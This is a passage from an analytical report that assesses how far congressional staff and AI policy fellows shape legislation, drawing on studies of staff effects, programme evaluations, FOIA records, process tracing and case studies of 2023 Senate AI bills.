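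This makes slow changes an unlikely explanation, such as an aide who gradually improves until a better office notices, but it can't exclude sudden ones. If a member decides in January to lead on an issue and hires an aide for it the same month, the bills that follow will look like the aide's work. Kao and Ji tried to address this by using moves that had outside causes, such as a boss losing an election, and estimated a staff share of 85.5 percent. The margin of error was so wide that they treat the figure only as a sign that their main estimate isn't too high. The problem is especially likely with fellows, because an office often asks for an AI fellow when it has just decided to work on AI.

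Kao and Ji also tried different methods and outcome measures. The "effectiveness score" they used, which the Center for Effective Lawmaking publishes, gives more weight to important bills and to bills that get closer to becoming law.

| Outcome | Staff share, basic equation | Staff share, before and after moves | Staff share, Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills at introduction | 49% | about 40% | 37% |
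| Bills leaving committee or passing the House | 20–25% | 40–50% | mostly above 40% |
| Bills becoming law | about 40% | 40–50% | mostly above 40% |
| Effectiveness score | about 40% | 50–60% | 29% |

The first row is fairly consistent, though "at least 40 percent" is slightly too high, because one of the main estimates is 37 percent. Including staff who never changed offices raises that estimate to about 65 percent, assuming their abilities are distributed like those of staff who did.

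The estimates for enacted laws are much less reliable, because few bills become law. Kao and Ji also tested whether they could detect an aide's arrival in a new office using only the aide's estimated effect from other quarters. They could for bills introduced, bills leaving committee, bills passing the House and effectiveness scores, but not for laws. In the basic equation, staff matter less in the middle of the legislative process and more again at the end. Kao and Ji suggest that negotiations with the Senate and the White House take extra staff time. That is possible, but the dip doesn't appear with the other two methods, so it may not be real. The study is good evidence that staff affect how many bills an office sponsors, but only suggestive evidence that they affect how many become law.

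The effect is also very uneven across staffers. In the Bayesian version, the average staffer adds 1.39 bills a quarter, but the fitted curve puts the median at about 0.005, or one bill in roughly 50 years. Most House aides answer mail, deal with the press or help constituents, so a low median is unsurprising. A handful of staffers add as many bills as a typical member does. If fellows vary even half as much, the total effect of 40 placements could depend mostly on two or three fellows, and a small sample could easily miss them or include only them.

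### Do shared staff make members more alike?

Earlier evidence is weaker, but it separates senior from more junior staff. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, asked whether two members who had employed the same person became more alike. They linked members who had shared a staffer in the current Congress or the previous two, and studied the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2010. Their model predicts each member's effectiveness score from seniority, committee posts, party status and other traits, plus the average score of the members linked to them:

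score = effect of the member's own traits + ρ × average score of linked members + error

If ρ is above zero, linked members resemble each other more than their other traits would predict. For senior aides such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the pooled estimate of ρ was 0.043, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0095 to 0.096. A member's predicted score rises by about 0.04 when the linked members' scores rise by one point, which is a small effect given that the average score is about 1. When Montgomery and Nyhan added policy staff such as legislative assistants, whose work is closest to a fellow's, ρ fell to 0.013 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

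The pattern was reversed for voting records. Sharing senior staff made no detectable difference, but in the larger network that included policy staff, ρ was 0.028 and its interval excluded zero. This is some evidence that policy aides influence the positions members take, though party and district explain nearly all of how members vote.

Members may simply hire people from offices like their own. To test for this, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at members who would share a senior aide only in a later Congress. An aide can't spread good habits to an office before arriving, so ρ should have been zero. The pooled estimate was 0.027, which they could not distinguish from either zero or the original 0.043. They advise caution about a fully causal reading.

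The results for individual Congresses are a reason for more caution. The 108th Congress (2003–2004) had the largest estimates for both real links (0.193) and future links (0.215). So in the Congress that contributes most to the finding, members resembled their future partners at least as much as their actual ones, which looks more like similar offices hiring from each other than like staff influence.

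The two House studies also disagree about whether aides have a lasting effect on the offices they leave, which matters for fellows. Montgomery and Nyhan assume they do, since otherwise an aide's old and new offices would have less reason to resemble each other. Kao and Ji tested for a lasting effect on the number of bills and found that an aide's effect on the old office was already indistinguishable from zero in the quarter the aide left. Their test is more direct, at least for output. An aide could still leave behind a habit of voting a certain way, which a count of bills would miss.

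### Does experience help?

Staff experience seems to help some members and not others. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) added up the years each House member's legislative aides had worked in Congress. They compared the same members in different Congresses between 1997 and 2013, so constant traits, such as a lasting interest in making law, could not explain the result. On average, members had slightly higher effectiveness scores when their staff were more experienced, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.11).

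For committee chairs, by contrast, about 7.5 more years of combined staff experience was associated with a rise of one full point in the score, which is what an average member achieves in a whole Congress. For first-term members, five more years was associated with a score about 11 percent higher, though the interval ran from just above zero to 21 percent. The benefit faded after the second term. Crosson and colleagues found no general advantage in having a larger legislative staff or spending more on it.

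Their comparison can't rule out that a member who has just become ambitious also starts hiring veterans. Evidence on future lobbyists has a similar problem. House offices that employ people who later become lobbyists tend to sponsor more bills and have higher effectiveness scores. These staffers may be unusually capable, or they may choose members with promising careers because the job will look good later. Kao and Ji found that more productive staffers have shorter careers in Congress, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

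A new AI fellow has usually never worked in Congress, so the fellow would add nothing to a new member's office on the measure that Crosson and colleagues use. Experience seems to help in those offices, and a veteran aide who knows little about AI might be more useful there. A chair can already turn to experienced staff who know how to move a bill, so technical knowledge may be scarcer. None of these studies tests that directly.

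### What technologists did in their host offices

The closest study of fellows themselves is Shorr's (2018) *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, an evaluation of TechCongress' first three classes. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). He asked the fellows which tools they had used in their most significant work, and several named more than one.

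| Activity | Fellows who named it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Hearings | 6 |
| Meetings with visitors to the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos or reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

Only two of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed mentioned bills. Shorr says this is because bills are difficult and slow to write and pass, while letters are easy to learn and can have quick results. For that reason, one fellow worked on amendments to other people's bills that had a decent chance of passing. The number may also be low because of when the interviews took place. Five of the fellows were still in their placements, and Shorr had waited only until their third month to talk to them, so some may have worked on a bill later in the year.

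Both fellows and supervisors thought technical knowledge was most useful in meetings with companies and lobbyists, where a fellow could tell whether a claim about a product made sense. This is plausible, because aides without that help often depend on the same visitors for explanations. Technical knowledge could also change legislation without leaving much trace, since a member who hears that a company's objection is false may keep a clause that would otherwise have been dropped. One fellow phoned other offices to argue against technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to drop one, which would count as a lost bill in Kao and Ji's data.

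One supervisor credited a fellow with making the office "so much faster", and another compared the difference to going from ordinary to high-definition television. Taken literally, both comments describe an office doing what it would have done anyway, only faster or better. A third supervisor rated the fellows on a par with those from other programmes, and better than some from a health policy fellowship. Another preferred them to AAAS fellows, who, the supervisor said, struggled to work outside their research specialty. These last two supervisors' comparisons bear on displacement because they suggest that a fellow from another programme would have been somewhat less useful, but still useful. Two opinions are limited evidence for this.

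A more basic limit is that Shorr didn't intend the evaluation as a test of impact. He states that the project "did not focus on judging performance" or look for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. He took the programme's success as evident from its placements, its reputation, the satisfaction of fellows and offices, and the two fellows whose host offices had hired them. He discussed some possible corrections in a separate confidential report. TechCongress commissioned the work with a gift from the Ford Foundation, according to *Our first three years*, which includes Shorr's summary. He interviewed no offices that had gone without a fellow, and he usually spoke to supervisors after hearing the fellow's version. The table is good evidence of how fellows spent their time, but it can't show what would have happened if they had stayed in their old jobs.

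It also describes a small programme in 2018, before general-purpose AI was a major subject for Congress. Two of the ten fellows made up its entire first class. In its early years TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but it wrote in a 2026 review of its recruitment that its definition of "technical" has changed as technology policy has spread into areas such as housing and health care. AI fellows in 2026 may do more work on bills simply because there are more AI bills.

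### Does any of this apply to AI fellows?

Kao and Ji's data contain no fellows, because the House doesn't pay them. If a TechCongress fellow helped write a bill in 2019, their equation attributed the fellow's work to colleagues or to the member. Kao and Ji also left out interns, part-time workers and anyone who had spent less than a year in Congress. By First Branch Forecast's count in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, interns and other non-permanent staff make up about 19 percent of Congress's workforce capacity, close to the 21 percent for legislative staff.

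All three statistical studies cover personal offices in the House, while many fellows work in the Senate or for committees. The chair's staff control a bill's text once it reaches committee, so a fellow working for a committee might matter more than these studies imply. Kao and Ji cite earlier work that found that committees with experienced staff produce more legislation, but this again refers to experience in Congress, which few fellows have.

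**Short terms.** The aides in Kao and Ji's study affected output in the same quarter they changed offices. But the average mover had a House career of nearly four years and already knew how Congress worked, while fellows have more to learn. TechCongress' *What We Learned* claims that the programme's first two fellows were working much like regular staff within days. The people Shorr interviewed more often said adjusting took one or two months, and one fellow admitted to having "probably created more work" for colleagues at the start. Two months is a sixth of a twelve-month placement, which is a real loss but leaves most of the term for useful work.

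The fellow's departure is a bigger problem. If output falls back as soon as an aide leaves, the office will be no more productive after a one-year fellowship than before it. But a bill the fellow drafted can stay alive for the rest of that Congress, and another member can reintroduce it in the next with the fellow's definitions intact. Kao and Ji tested whether departed staff still affected their old office's output, so their test would not detect an old clause that survives in another member's bill.

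Fellows' junior rank may matter less for introducing bills than for passing them. Kao and Ji estimate that a person in most legislative jobs adds three or four times as much to an office's bill count as the same person would in a typical job, while a chief of staff, who has a whole office to run, adds less than a third as much. Fellows usually do legislative work, so they are fairly well placed to get bills introduced. But in Montgomery and Nyhan's study, only senior staff had a detectable link with effectiveness, which depends on moving bills through the House. A fellow will generally need a senior colleague to do the bargaining that moves a bill forward.

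**Specialist knowledge** is the main thing AI fellows are supposed to add, but the statistical studies hardly measure it. Montgomery and Nyhan tried to build separate networks for staff with particular issue specialties, but found only a handful of links in each Congress, too few to use. Kao and Ji found that staff within an office are highly substitutable, so that one excellent aide is worth about as much as several decent ones with the same total ability. Their result concerns the number of bills, which an office can keep up by working on something other than AI, so it doesn't show that an office could easily replace its AI fellow.

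The fellows Shorr interviewed disagreed about how much expertise helps. One, who had more policy experience than most, attributed success in Congress to being an activist rather than an engineer. Another worried about being overconfident outside his field. He had disagreed with two other fellows about an issue he knew well, and said this had made him more cautious about issues where he had no direct experience. An AI fellow who has trained language models may need the same caution when working on chip manufacturing.

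Research on state legislatures, where several members may share an aide, starts from the hypothesis that staff can connect legislators only if they have specialised knowledge, a wide network from working in different roles, and the legislators' trust. New fellows have the knowledge but seldom the network, and they have about a year to earn the trust. Kao and Ji's results suggest that good staff also add more when the member is effective, so the same fellow would probably achieve more with an active senator than with a member who rarely gets anything passed.

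None of the main outcomes would capture changes to what a bill contains, which are the kind AI fellows are most likely to make. Suppose a fellow persuades an office to apply a testing requirement only to the most expensive AI models, or to all models that federal agencies buy. That choice could determine whether five companies or five hundred have to comply, but the office has introduced one bill either way. The effectiveness score also doesn't count amendments, as Crosson and colleagues acknowledge, so a member who gets an AI provision into someone else's NDAA receives no credit for it. They argue that counting amendments makes little difference to which kinds of members score well. That supports using the score to compare kinds of members, but it doesn't help in judging one fellow's amendment.

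Kao and Ji came closest to measuring the content of bills, estimating the ideology of each office's bills from how members voted on them. Members accounted for about 70 percent of the left-right differences between offices. Staff seemed to make the most extreme offices in each party more moderate, but that effect largely disappears when Kao and Ji use cosponsors instead of votes. Staff accounted for 78 percent of the differences on a second dimension, which covers disagreements that don't follow the usual party lines. Many AI questions are of that kind, so the figure gives some support to the view that fellows have influence. But political scientists have trouble saying what this dimension means, and two AI bills with different definitions would get the same estimate if the same members voted for them.

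Bill counts are probably also becoming less informative. Staff told Politico that using AI to draft legislation is becoming routine in the House, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. If a chatbot can produce a draft in minutes, an extra bill is weaker evidence of an aide's skill than it was in 2016. The counts also leave out much drafting work, since the House's Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, nearly three for every one that members introduced.

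Those lawyers also make it harder to say who writes the law. Kao and Ji assume that staffers write members' bills. Cross and Gluck (2020), in *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, drew on two years of confidential interviews in Congress's nonpartisan offices and concluded that the experts there, not members' political staffs, write the text of the laws. Both can be right. A fellow may have chosen which AI models a bill covers while a lawyer wrote the wording, and another fellow may get credit for a definition that a lawyer supplied.

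## How can one tell whether a fellow shaped a particular text?

Memos, emails and marked-up drafts would show who proposed a clause, who decided to include it and what the bill would have contained otherwise, but they hardly ever become public.

The law protects some drafting records. The U.S. Code (2022) requires the House's Legislative Counsel to maintain an attorney-client relationship in all its communications with members and committees. Its lawyers normally won't even confirm that a member's office asked for help. The member's office can still share its own drafts with a researcher, but few offices have a reason to, because the member takes credit for the bill.

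Fellows are likely to overstate their role in private and understate it in public. Someone applying for a job after the fellowship benefits from saying they wrote section 4 of a well-known bill, but saying so in public would embarrass the member and help critics who think donors are buying legislation.

The programmes have similar incentives. TechCongress needs applicants and donors, and its website credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from Xinjiang. Horizon has faced more suspicion about its donors' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Horizon as saying that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". The contrast probably reflects the programmes' audiences more than any difference in their fellows' influence.

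### What the evidence from Congress can prove

The easiest check is to compare dates. If the office had settled the text in August and the fellow arrived in September, the fellow didn't shape it. But overlapping dates prove only that a fellow had the opportunity to shape the text, and dates are often missing. TechCongress lists its past host offices without saying when each had a fellow. The list includes Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, who all had Horizon fellows in 2023, so readers can't tell from it which programme's fellow, if either, was there when a particular bill took shape.

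The office's earlier bills are just as easy to check, because the Library of Congress publishes them online. The effectiveness scores that Crosson and colleagues used draw on the Library's records back to 1973. If a senator's 2021 bill already contained the same reporting rule, a fellow who came in 2023 can't have originated it. A sudden interest in AI is harder to interpret. It might be due to the fellow, but many offices without one also became interested soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

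Researchers can also compare a bill with think tanks' proposals. A long run of identical words usually means one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third, which is often existing law because drafters like to reuse definitions Congress has enacted. An unusual number or a shared mistake is better evidence of copying. But even a perfect match doesn't show who brought the text into the office. The think tank could have emailed it to any aide, including one who had never spoken to the fellow.

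Successive drafts are much more informative. If a reporting rule first appears in the third draft, and the fellow wrote a memo proposing it after the second, the fellow probably had something to do with it. The drafts don't show whether a senior aide had told the fellow to write the memo.

Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, compared science and engineering fellows with the legislative staff they worked with. They expected fellows to use science more often to help an office decide, but both groups used it mostly to support positions the office had already taken, in almost equal proportions. The research began with 16 in-depth interviews and 42 structured ones with staff between 2017 and 2019, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, and it covered energy, environment and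 science rather than AI. An office that has already decided to regulate AI may still let a fellow choose which models to cover. But a memo is strong evidence of a fellow's influence only if it predates the office's decision, not just the bill.

Supervisors usually know when that decision was made and who argued for what, but they tend to judge fellows kindly. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, a former member of the California State Assembly who had employed eight fellows wrote that all of them "made substantial contributions to passing legislation". He has a doctorate in astrophysics and chaired a committee that handled technical bills on toxic materials, so he could judge their work. But if supervisors praise every fellow, a researcher can't use their praise to tell an influential fellow from an ordinary one. It would be more useful to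 ask which sentence of the bill would be different if the fellow had gone elsewhere, and who would have done the work instead.

People who opposed the clause have less reason to flatter the fellow. A lobbyist who tried to remove it may remember that the senator's legislative director was ready to drop it until the fellow objected. Opponents can exaggerate too, particularly if blaming an outside donor helps their case, and it matters whether they were present when the text was negotiated. The Washington Examiner quotes Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, who calls fellows' work on AI policy a conflict of interest, but his objection is about who should write laws and doesn't show that a fellow changed one.

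Fellows' published profiles are useful mainly for establishing what the fellows worked on. One Horizon profile says a fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls", which could mean that she argued for controls or that she helped colleagues who had already decided on them. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, so it has little reason to invent such a detail. The profile is therefore fairly good evidence of what she worked on, but poor evidence of her effect. An office's silence is even harder to interpret. Senator Jim Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether its Horizon fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act, a chip export bill, but offices ignore reporters' questions for many reasons.

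### What agency records can reveal

Researchers can find out more about fellows' work in agencies than in Congress, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request executive-branch records without giving a reason, but Congress exempted itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023) explains that the Act also doesn't cover the president's immediate staff or White House units whose only job is to advise the president, so researchers can't use it to request the records of some fellows in the White House.

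Researchers can still get some congressional correspondence from agencies. Suppose a fellow in a Senate office emails a draft bill to the Commerce Department for comment. The department can withhold the email as a congressional record only if Congress showed "a clear intent to control the document" when it created or sent it. A blanket claim over all correspondence may be too general, and an objection made after someone has sued for the email is too late. Even if the email isn't a congressional record, the department might withhold it under one of the Act's nine exemptions.

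Emails from the National Science Foundation (NSF) show how much such records can reveal about one person's role. The group Democracy Forward obtained them under FOIA, and FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* described them in 2026. They date from April and May 2025 and mostly concern one member of the team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Though not a fellow, he was also a newcomer whose influence outsiders could only guess at.

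The emails connect him to particular decisions. On 24 April the NSF's chief operating officer forwarded colleagues a list of grants that she said were the first he wanted the agency to terminate. She noted that many came from programmes Congress had required. In another exchange, an official said the agency's "DOGE rep" had picked out 500 awards. Staff were checking how many of them were among the 406 grants the NSF had already terminated or the 782 it was reviewing. Only grants on neither list would clearly have been his additions.

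In a second chain of emails, an adviser to Florida's governor sent a table of grants to the Department of Homeland Security on 16 May. The DOGE team member forwarded it to an NSF official on 29 May and asked for any grants that were still active to be cancelled. The next day an employee replied that two of the 12 NSF awards on the list hadn't been terminated. The team member's request could therefore have changed the outcome for at most two grants. A researcher who had only that request might have credited him with cancelling all 12 and with selecting them, which someone in Florida had done.

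Records can also be used to check public denials. On 19 May he wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list" of grants to terminate. At a hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the White House wasn't involved in deciding which proposals the NSF funds. After the release, the White House replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

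But the NSF redacted the list, and the recipient of that message is unknown. The public also learned of the emails more than a year after they were written. FOIA gives agencies 20 business days to respond, but complicated requests often take longer. The NSF put one such request, McDonald's *Documentation of keyword-based vetting process of active awards* (2025), in a separate queue for complex cases. Someone studying an AI fellow would do best to request emails to and from the fellow about one named document over a few months. If the fellow was on an IPA assignment, the written agreement setting out their duties would also be worth requesting.

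### Process tracing with an invented bill

Suppose a senator introduces a bill in June that makes AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. Section 4 requires them to send the results to the Commerce Department within 30 days. A fellow who joined the senator's office the previous September now tells friends, "Section 4 was my idea."

Section 4 could have got into the bill in at least three other ways. The senator or a senior aide may have wanted it from the start and asked the fellow to write it up. A think tank or company may have suggested it to another aide. Or a cosponsor's staff may have demanded it as a condition of the cosponsor's support. A researcher using process tracing works out what evidence to expect if each explanation were true, preferably before looking at the documents.

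If the fellow's claim to have shaped section 4 is right, the section can't appear in a draft from August, before the placement began. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Failing it rules the claim out, but passing it proves little, since section 4 would also be missing from the August draft if a cosponsor had asked for it the following May.

Other evidence would nearly prove the claim, such as an email from the legislative director telling the fellow, "I wanted to leave reporting out, but you've convinced me." The director would be unlikely to write this if the fellow hadn't made the difference. Looking for such evidence is called a smoking-gun test. Not finding it barely weakens the claim, because people who work a few feet apart seldom put such things in writing.

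Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun. Suppose the researcher gets hold of a memo in which the fellow argues for a reporting rule, dated two weeks before section 4 first appears in a draft. Bayes' rule says how much this should change the researcher's mind:

probability of an explanation after seeing the memo = (its probability before × the chance of such a memo if it is true) ÷ the sum of the same product for all the explanations

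With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Who was responsible for section 4 | Probability before | Chance of such a memo | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fellow persuaded the office | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 50% |
| The senator or a senior aide had already decided | 40% | 20% | 0.08 | 33% |
| A think tank or company suggested it to another aide | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 13% |
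| A cosponsor's staff demanded it | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 4% |

The products add up to 0.24, and 0.12 is half of that, so the memo raises the probability that the fellow persuaded the office from 20 to 50 percent. That is a big increase, but it is still equally likely that the fellow didn't persuade the office.

The answer is sensitive to the second row. The findings of Akerlof and colleagues suggest that a fellow might quite often write a memo supporting something the office had already decided. If the chance of that is 50 percent instead of 20, the products add up to 0.36 and the probability that the fellow shaped the text is only 33 percent. A researcher could refine the estimate by reading the fellow's other memos. If most of them argue for things the office was already doing, this one probably does too.

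One can combine several pieces of evidence by repeating the calculation for each, as long as they are independent. A supervisor's interview and a published profile may both rely on the fellow's own account, and treating them as independent would count that account twice.

Even a fellow who persuaded the office may not have been necessary. The earlier example of displacement assumed a 60 percent chance that the office would have found a replacement. If the replacement had an even chance of winning the same argument, there is a 30 percent chance that section 4 would have been in the bill anyway. The probability that the placement made the difference is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent. No memo from the fellow can settle whether the placement was necessary. The best available evidence would be what similar offices without a fellow wrote in the same months.

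### Measuring an average effect

Case studies also tend to begin with bills that people already associate with fellows, so they provide little evidence about the typical placement. To learn about typical placements, a researcher needs to compare many offices on an outcome that fellows could plausibly affect.

A trial in the 116th Congress (2019–2020) shows why it matters which outcome a study measures. Its organisers "randomized 96 congressional offices", they wrote in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology). Some offices got help from a programme that matches them with researchers, and the others didn't. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that offices with this help were over 20 percent more likely to introduce bills on children and families that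 included research evidence. They didn't introduce more bills, so a study that only counted bills would have found no effect. Many of the programme's evaluators also developed it, and citing research in a bill is a modest achievement, but random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than anything available on fellows.

For AI fellows, a suitable outcome might be whether an office gets at least one specific, workable AI provision into a bill or amendment within a year. People who don't know which offices had fellows could judge the texts. The number of offices needed depends on the size of the effect. The figures below use invented success rates and the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

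| Outcome within a year | Without a fellow | With a fellow | Offices needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific AI provision introduced | 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| Specific AI provision introduced | 30% | 40% | about 350 |
| AI provision becomes law | 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |

The second and last rows are impossible because each would need more offices than Congress has voting members (535). Even the first would take years. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon placements in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats, and TechCongress places about 15 people a year. If the two programmes together supplied 20 suitable placements a year, it would take four and a half years to reach the 90 needed for the first row. The sample would have to be larger still if a few exceptional fellows accounted for most of the total effect, as a few exceptional aides did in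 Kao and Ji's study of staff who changed offices.

The most practical design compares offices that offered a fellow a place and got one with offices that made an offer but didn't get a fellow. The programmes would have to share their records of offers, but the rest of the data is public. Some of the offices that missed out would hire someone or take another programme's fellow. They should stay in the comparison, because they show what offices do when they don't get the fellow they wanted. The difference between the groups then estimates t1 − (1 − a) × t0, the part of the earlier formula that accounts for displacement.

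Fellows' influence is hard to measure because they choose where they work. AGU, a society of earth and space scientists with its own congressional fellowship, says the match depends partly on the topics on offer, the politics of the member of Congress and the office's culture (AGU 2023). Fellows who want to accomplish something will prefer offices that are already about to do so, which makes the placements look more effective than they are. Comparing only offices that the same fellow found hard to choose between would reduce this bias but leave fewer offices to study.

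A second approach follows the same offices before and after a placement. Suppose host offices go from one AI provision a year to three, while similar offices without fellows go from one to two and a half. The estimated effect is half a provision a year, because the rest of the increase would probably have happened anyway. This approach needs only placement dates and published bills, and it needs fewer offices because each office's earlier output helps predict its later output. If the correlation between the two is 0.6, about 58 offices in each group would give roughly the same precision as 90 without the earlier data.

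The weakness, as in studies of staff who change jobs, is that an office may ask for a fellow because it has just decided to work on AI. A researcher can adjust for a rise in output that began months before the fellow arrived, but not for a decision the senator made the month before.

Random assignment would solve this. After the interviews, each fellow would choose two offices they would be happy to join from those that wanted them, and a coin toss would decide where they went. Ninety fellows would produce 90 pairs of offices, with a fellow in only one office of each pair. Experiments on Congress are feasible at this scale. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between its donors and 191 congressional offices to test whether contributions buy access. But a placement costs more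 than $100,000 and takes up a year of someone's career, which is far more money and time than asking for a meeting requires.

The remaining biases would mostly make fellows look less effective. Fellows talk to other offices, so a good idea may end up in a bill from the office that lost the coin toss. Some fellows may work less hard if they secretly preferred the other office. The results would apply only to offices that fellows were willing to join, and might not hold for a new House member whom no fellow picked. Fellowship programmes might also refuse to take part, since an office that loses a fellow to a coin toss may not apply again.

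None of these designs suits agencies well, because the fellows' work has no common outcome to compare. One fellow may work on chip export licences and another on hospital software. But agency emails are at least partly open to public records requests, so process tracing works better in agencies than in Congress.

A cheaper option would be to choose 20 placements at random and trace each one, whether or not anyone had credited the fellow with anything. This would avoid studying only famous bills. The estimate would be imprecise: if three of the 20 fellows had changed a text, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. That would still be enough to reject the idea that most fellows change legal texts.

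## What did fellows change in Congress's general AI bills, 2023–2026?

In October 2023, Politico asked six congressional offices what their Horizon fellows were doing. The answers, reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, revealed little. Two offices said their fellow had mostly worked on something other than general AI bills.

Other reporting from that year shows who else handled AI in the same offices. In June, Axios profiled the Democratic aides in charge of AI (Axios, 2023), and in July it profiled their Republican counterparts (Axios, 2023). In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a special group of six AAAS fellows who had just arrived in the Senate to work on AI. TechCongress publishes its own placements in lists such as *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) and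 *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

| Host office | What it told Politico about its Horizon fellow | Who else worked on AI there |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | Always worked under senior aides | An AAAS AI fellow from autumn 2023 |
| Senator Rounds | No reply | An adviser who had been with him since 2015; an AAAS AI fellow from autumn 2023; TechCongress fellows in 2025 and 2026 |
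| Senator Young | Worked on biosecurity, with limited involvement in AI | Two permanent aides, who led the work; an AAAS fellow, who helped draft legislation |
| Senator Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow worked on AI licensing | Not reported |
| House Science Committee | Advanced the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff | A Democratic aide who had covered AI since 2019; a TechCongress fellow from June 2023 |
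| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act | A TechCongress fellow from January 2023 |

Young's AI bills would probably have read the same without Horizon, because its fellow hardly worked on them and a mathematician from AAAS was already helping his office with drafting. The Commerce Committee's fellow worked on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and scientific research. Congress passed the act in July 2022, so the fellow may have helped carry it out rather than write it. According to Axios, the permanent aide who ran the committee's space and science staff had helped negotiate and draft the act.

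That leaves four offices where a Horizon fellow could have shaped a general AI bill. Politico wrote that fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", but its evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page and photographs of two fellows at a Senate meeting. The web page said fellows would be drafting legislation, which describes the job but doesn't show what any fellow drafted.

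Heinrich and Rounds each took an AI fellow from AAAS when they already had one from Horizon. This suggests that they could have found a replacement for the Horizon fellow, at least from that autumn, but also that they wanted more than one specialist. Without Horizon, each would probably have had one AI fellow instead of two. Substitutes were also limited. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, reports that AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Even if other programmes filled some of the remaining openings, this is better evidence of unmet demand than Horizon's statement that most of its fellows get several offers. The AAAS figures cover every field of science, though, and are weak evidence about prominent senators, who have the best chance of getting a fellow.

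### The hearing with Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful AI. TechCongress lists "helping organize" this hearing among its fellows' achievements. It doesn't say which office hosted the fellow or give any other details.

The programme's other records make the claim harder to check. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and TechCongress names him as a past host. But none of the ten placements TechCongress lists for January 2023 were in his office or with the Judiciary Committee, and the June 2023 class came too late. The fellow may have stayed on from an earlier class or come through another of the organisation's programmes. The claim could easily be true, since TechCongress would be taking a risk by inventing a role in such a well-known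 event.

Staff who organise a hearing invite witnesses, brief members and suggest questions. A fellow who understood language models could have improved all of this without changing whether the hearing took place. Blumenthal had his own reason to hold it. He said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake (Roll Call, *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). Altman was also willing to talk to Congress, and that same month he briefed about 60 members at an event that the congressional AI caucus helped host.

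Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing an AI-generated recording that imitated his voice, according to the law firm Akin's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). The recording does look like a technologist's work, and a fellow may have made it, but by 2023 an aide with no technical training could have done so with a commercial tool.

The hearing is also less likely to have caused the Senate's later work than its fame suggests. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Heinrich, Rounds and Young had agreed to join the majority leader's AI group before Altman testified, although the four senators first met the day after. The hearing did publicize one proposal, a national regulator for AI, which Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham discussed and Altman supported.

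### Licences for advanced AI

Four months later Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for an AI law that would require companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI and would have been a natural person for the office to ask about licensing. The senator's spokesperson would not say whether the office had asked, and told Politico only that Blumenthal makes his own decisions, which is little evidence either way.

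The idea of licensing was already circulating in Congress, so the fellow probably wasn't its source. On 19 April a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, emailed contacts a detailed licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Forty staffers represent only a small share of the 535 members' offices, but he presumably chose people who worked on AI, and Blumenthal's subcommittee was preparing a hearing on AI. Altman then publicly urged Congress to adopt licensing.

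The fellow's start date would help show how much influence the fellow could have had. Horizon's placements now begin in the summer. If this one did too, the fellow arrived after the May hearing and had at most a few months to influence the September framework. A fellow who had arrived the year before would have had much more opportunity.

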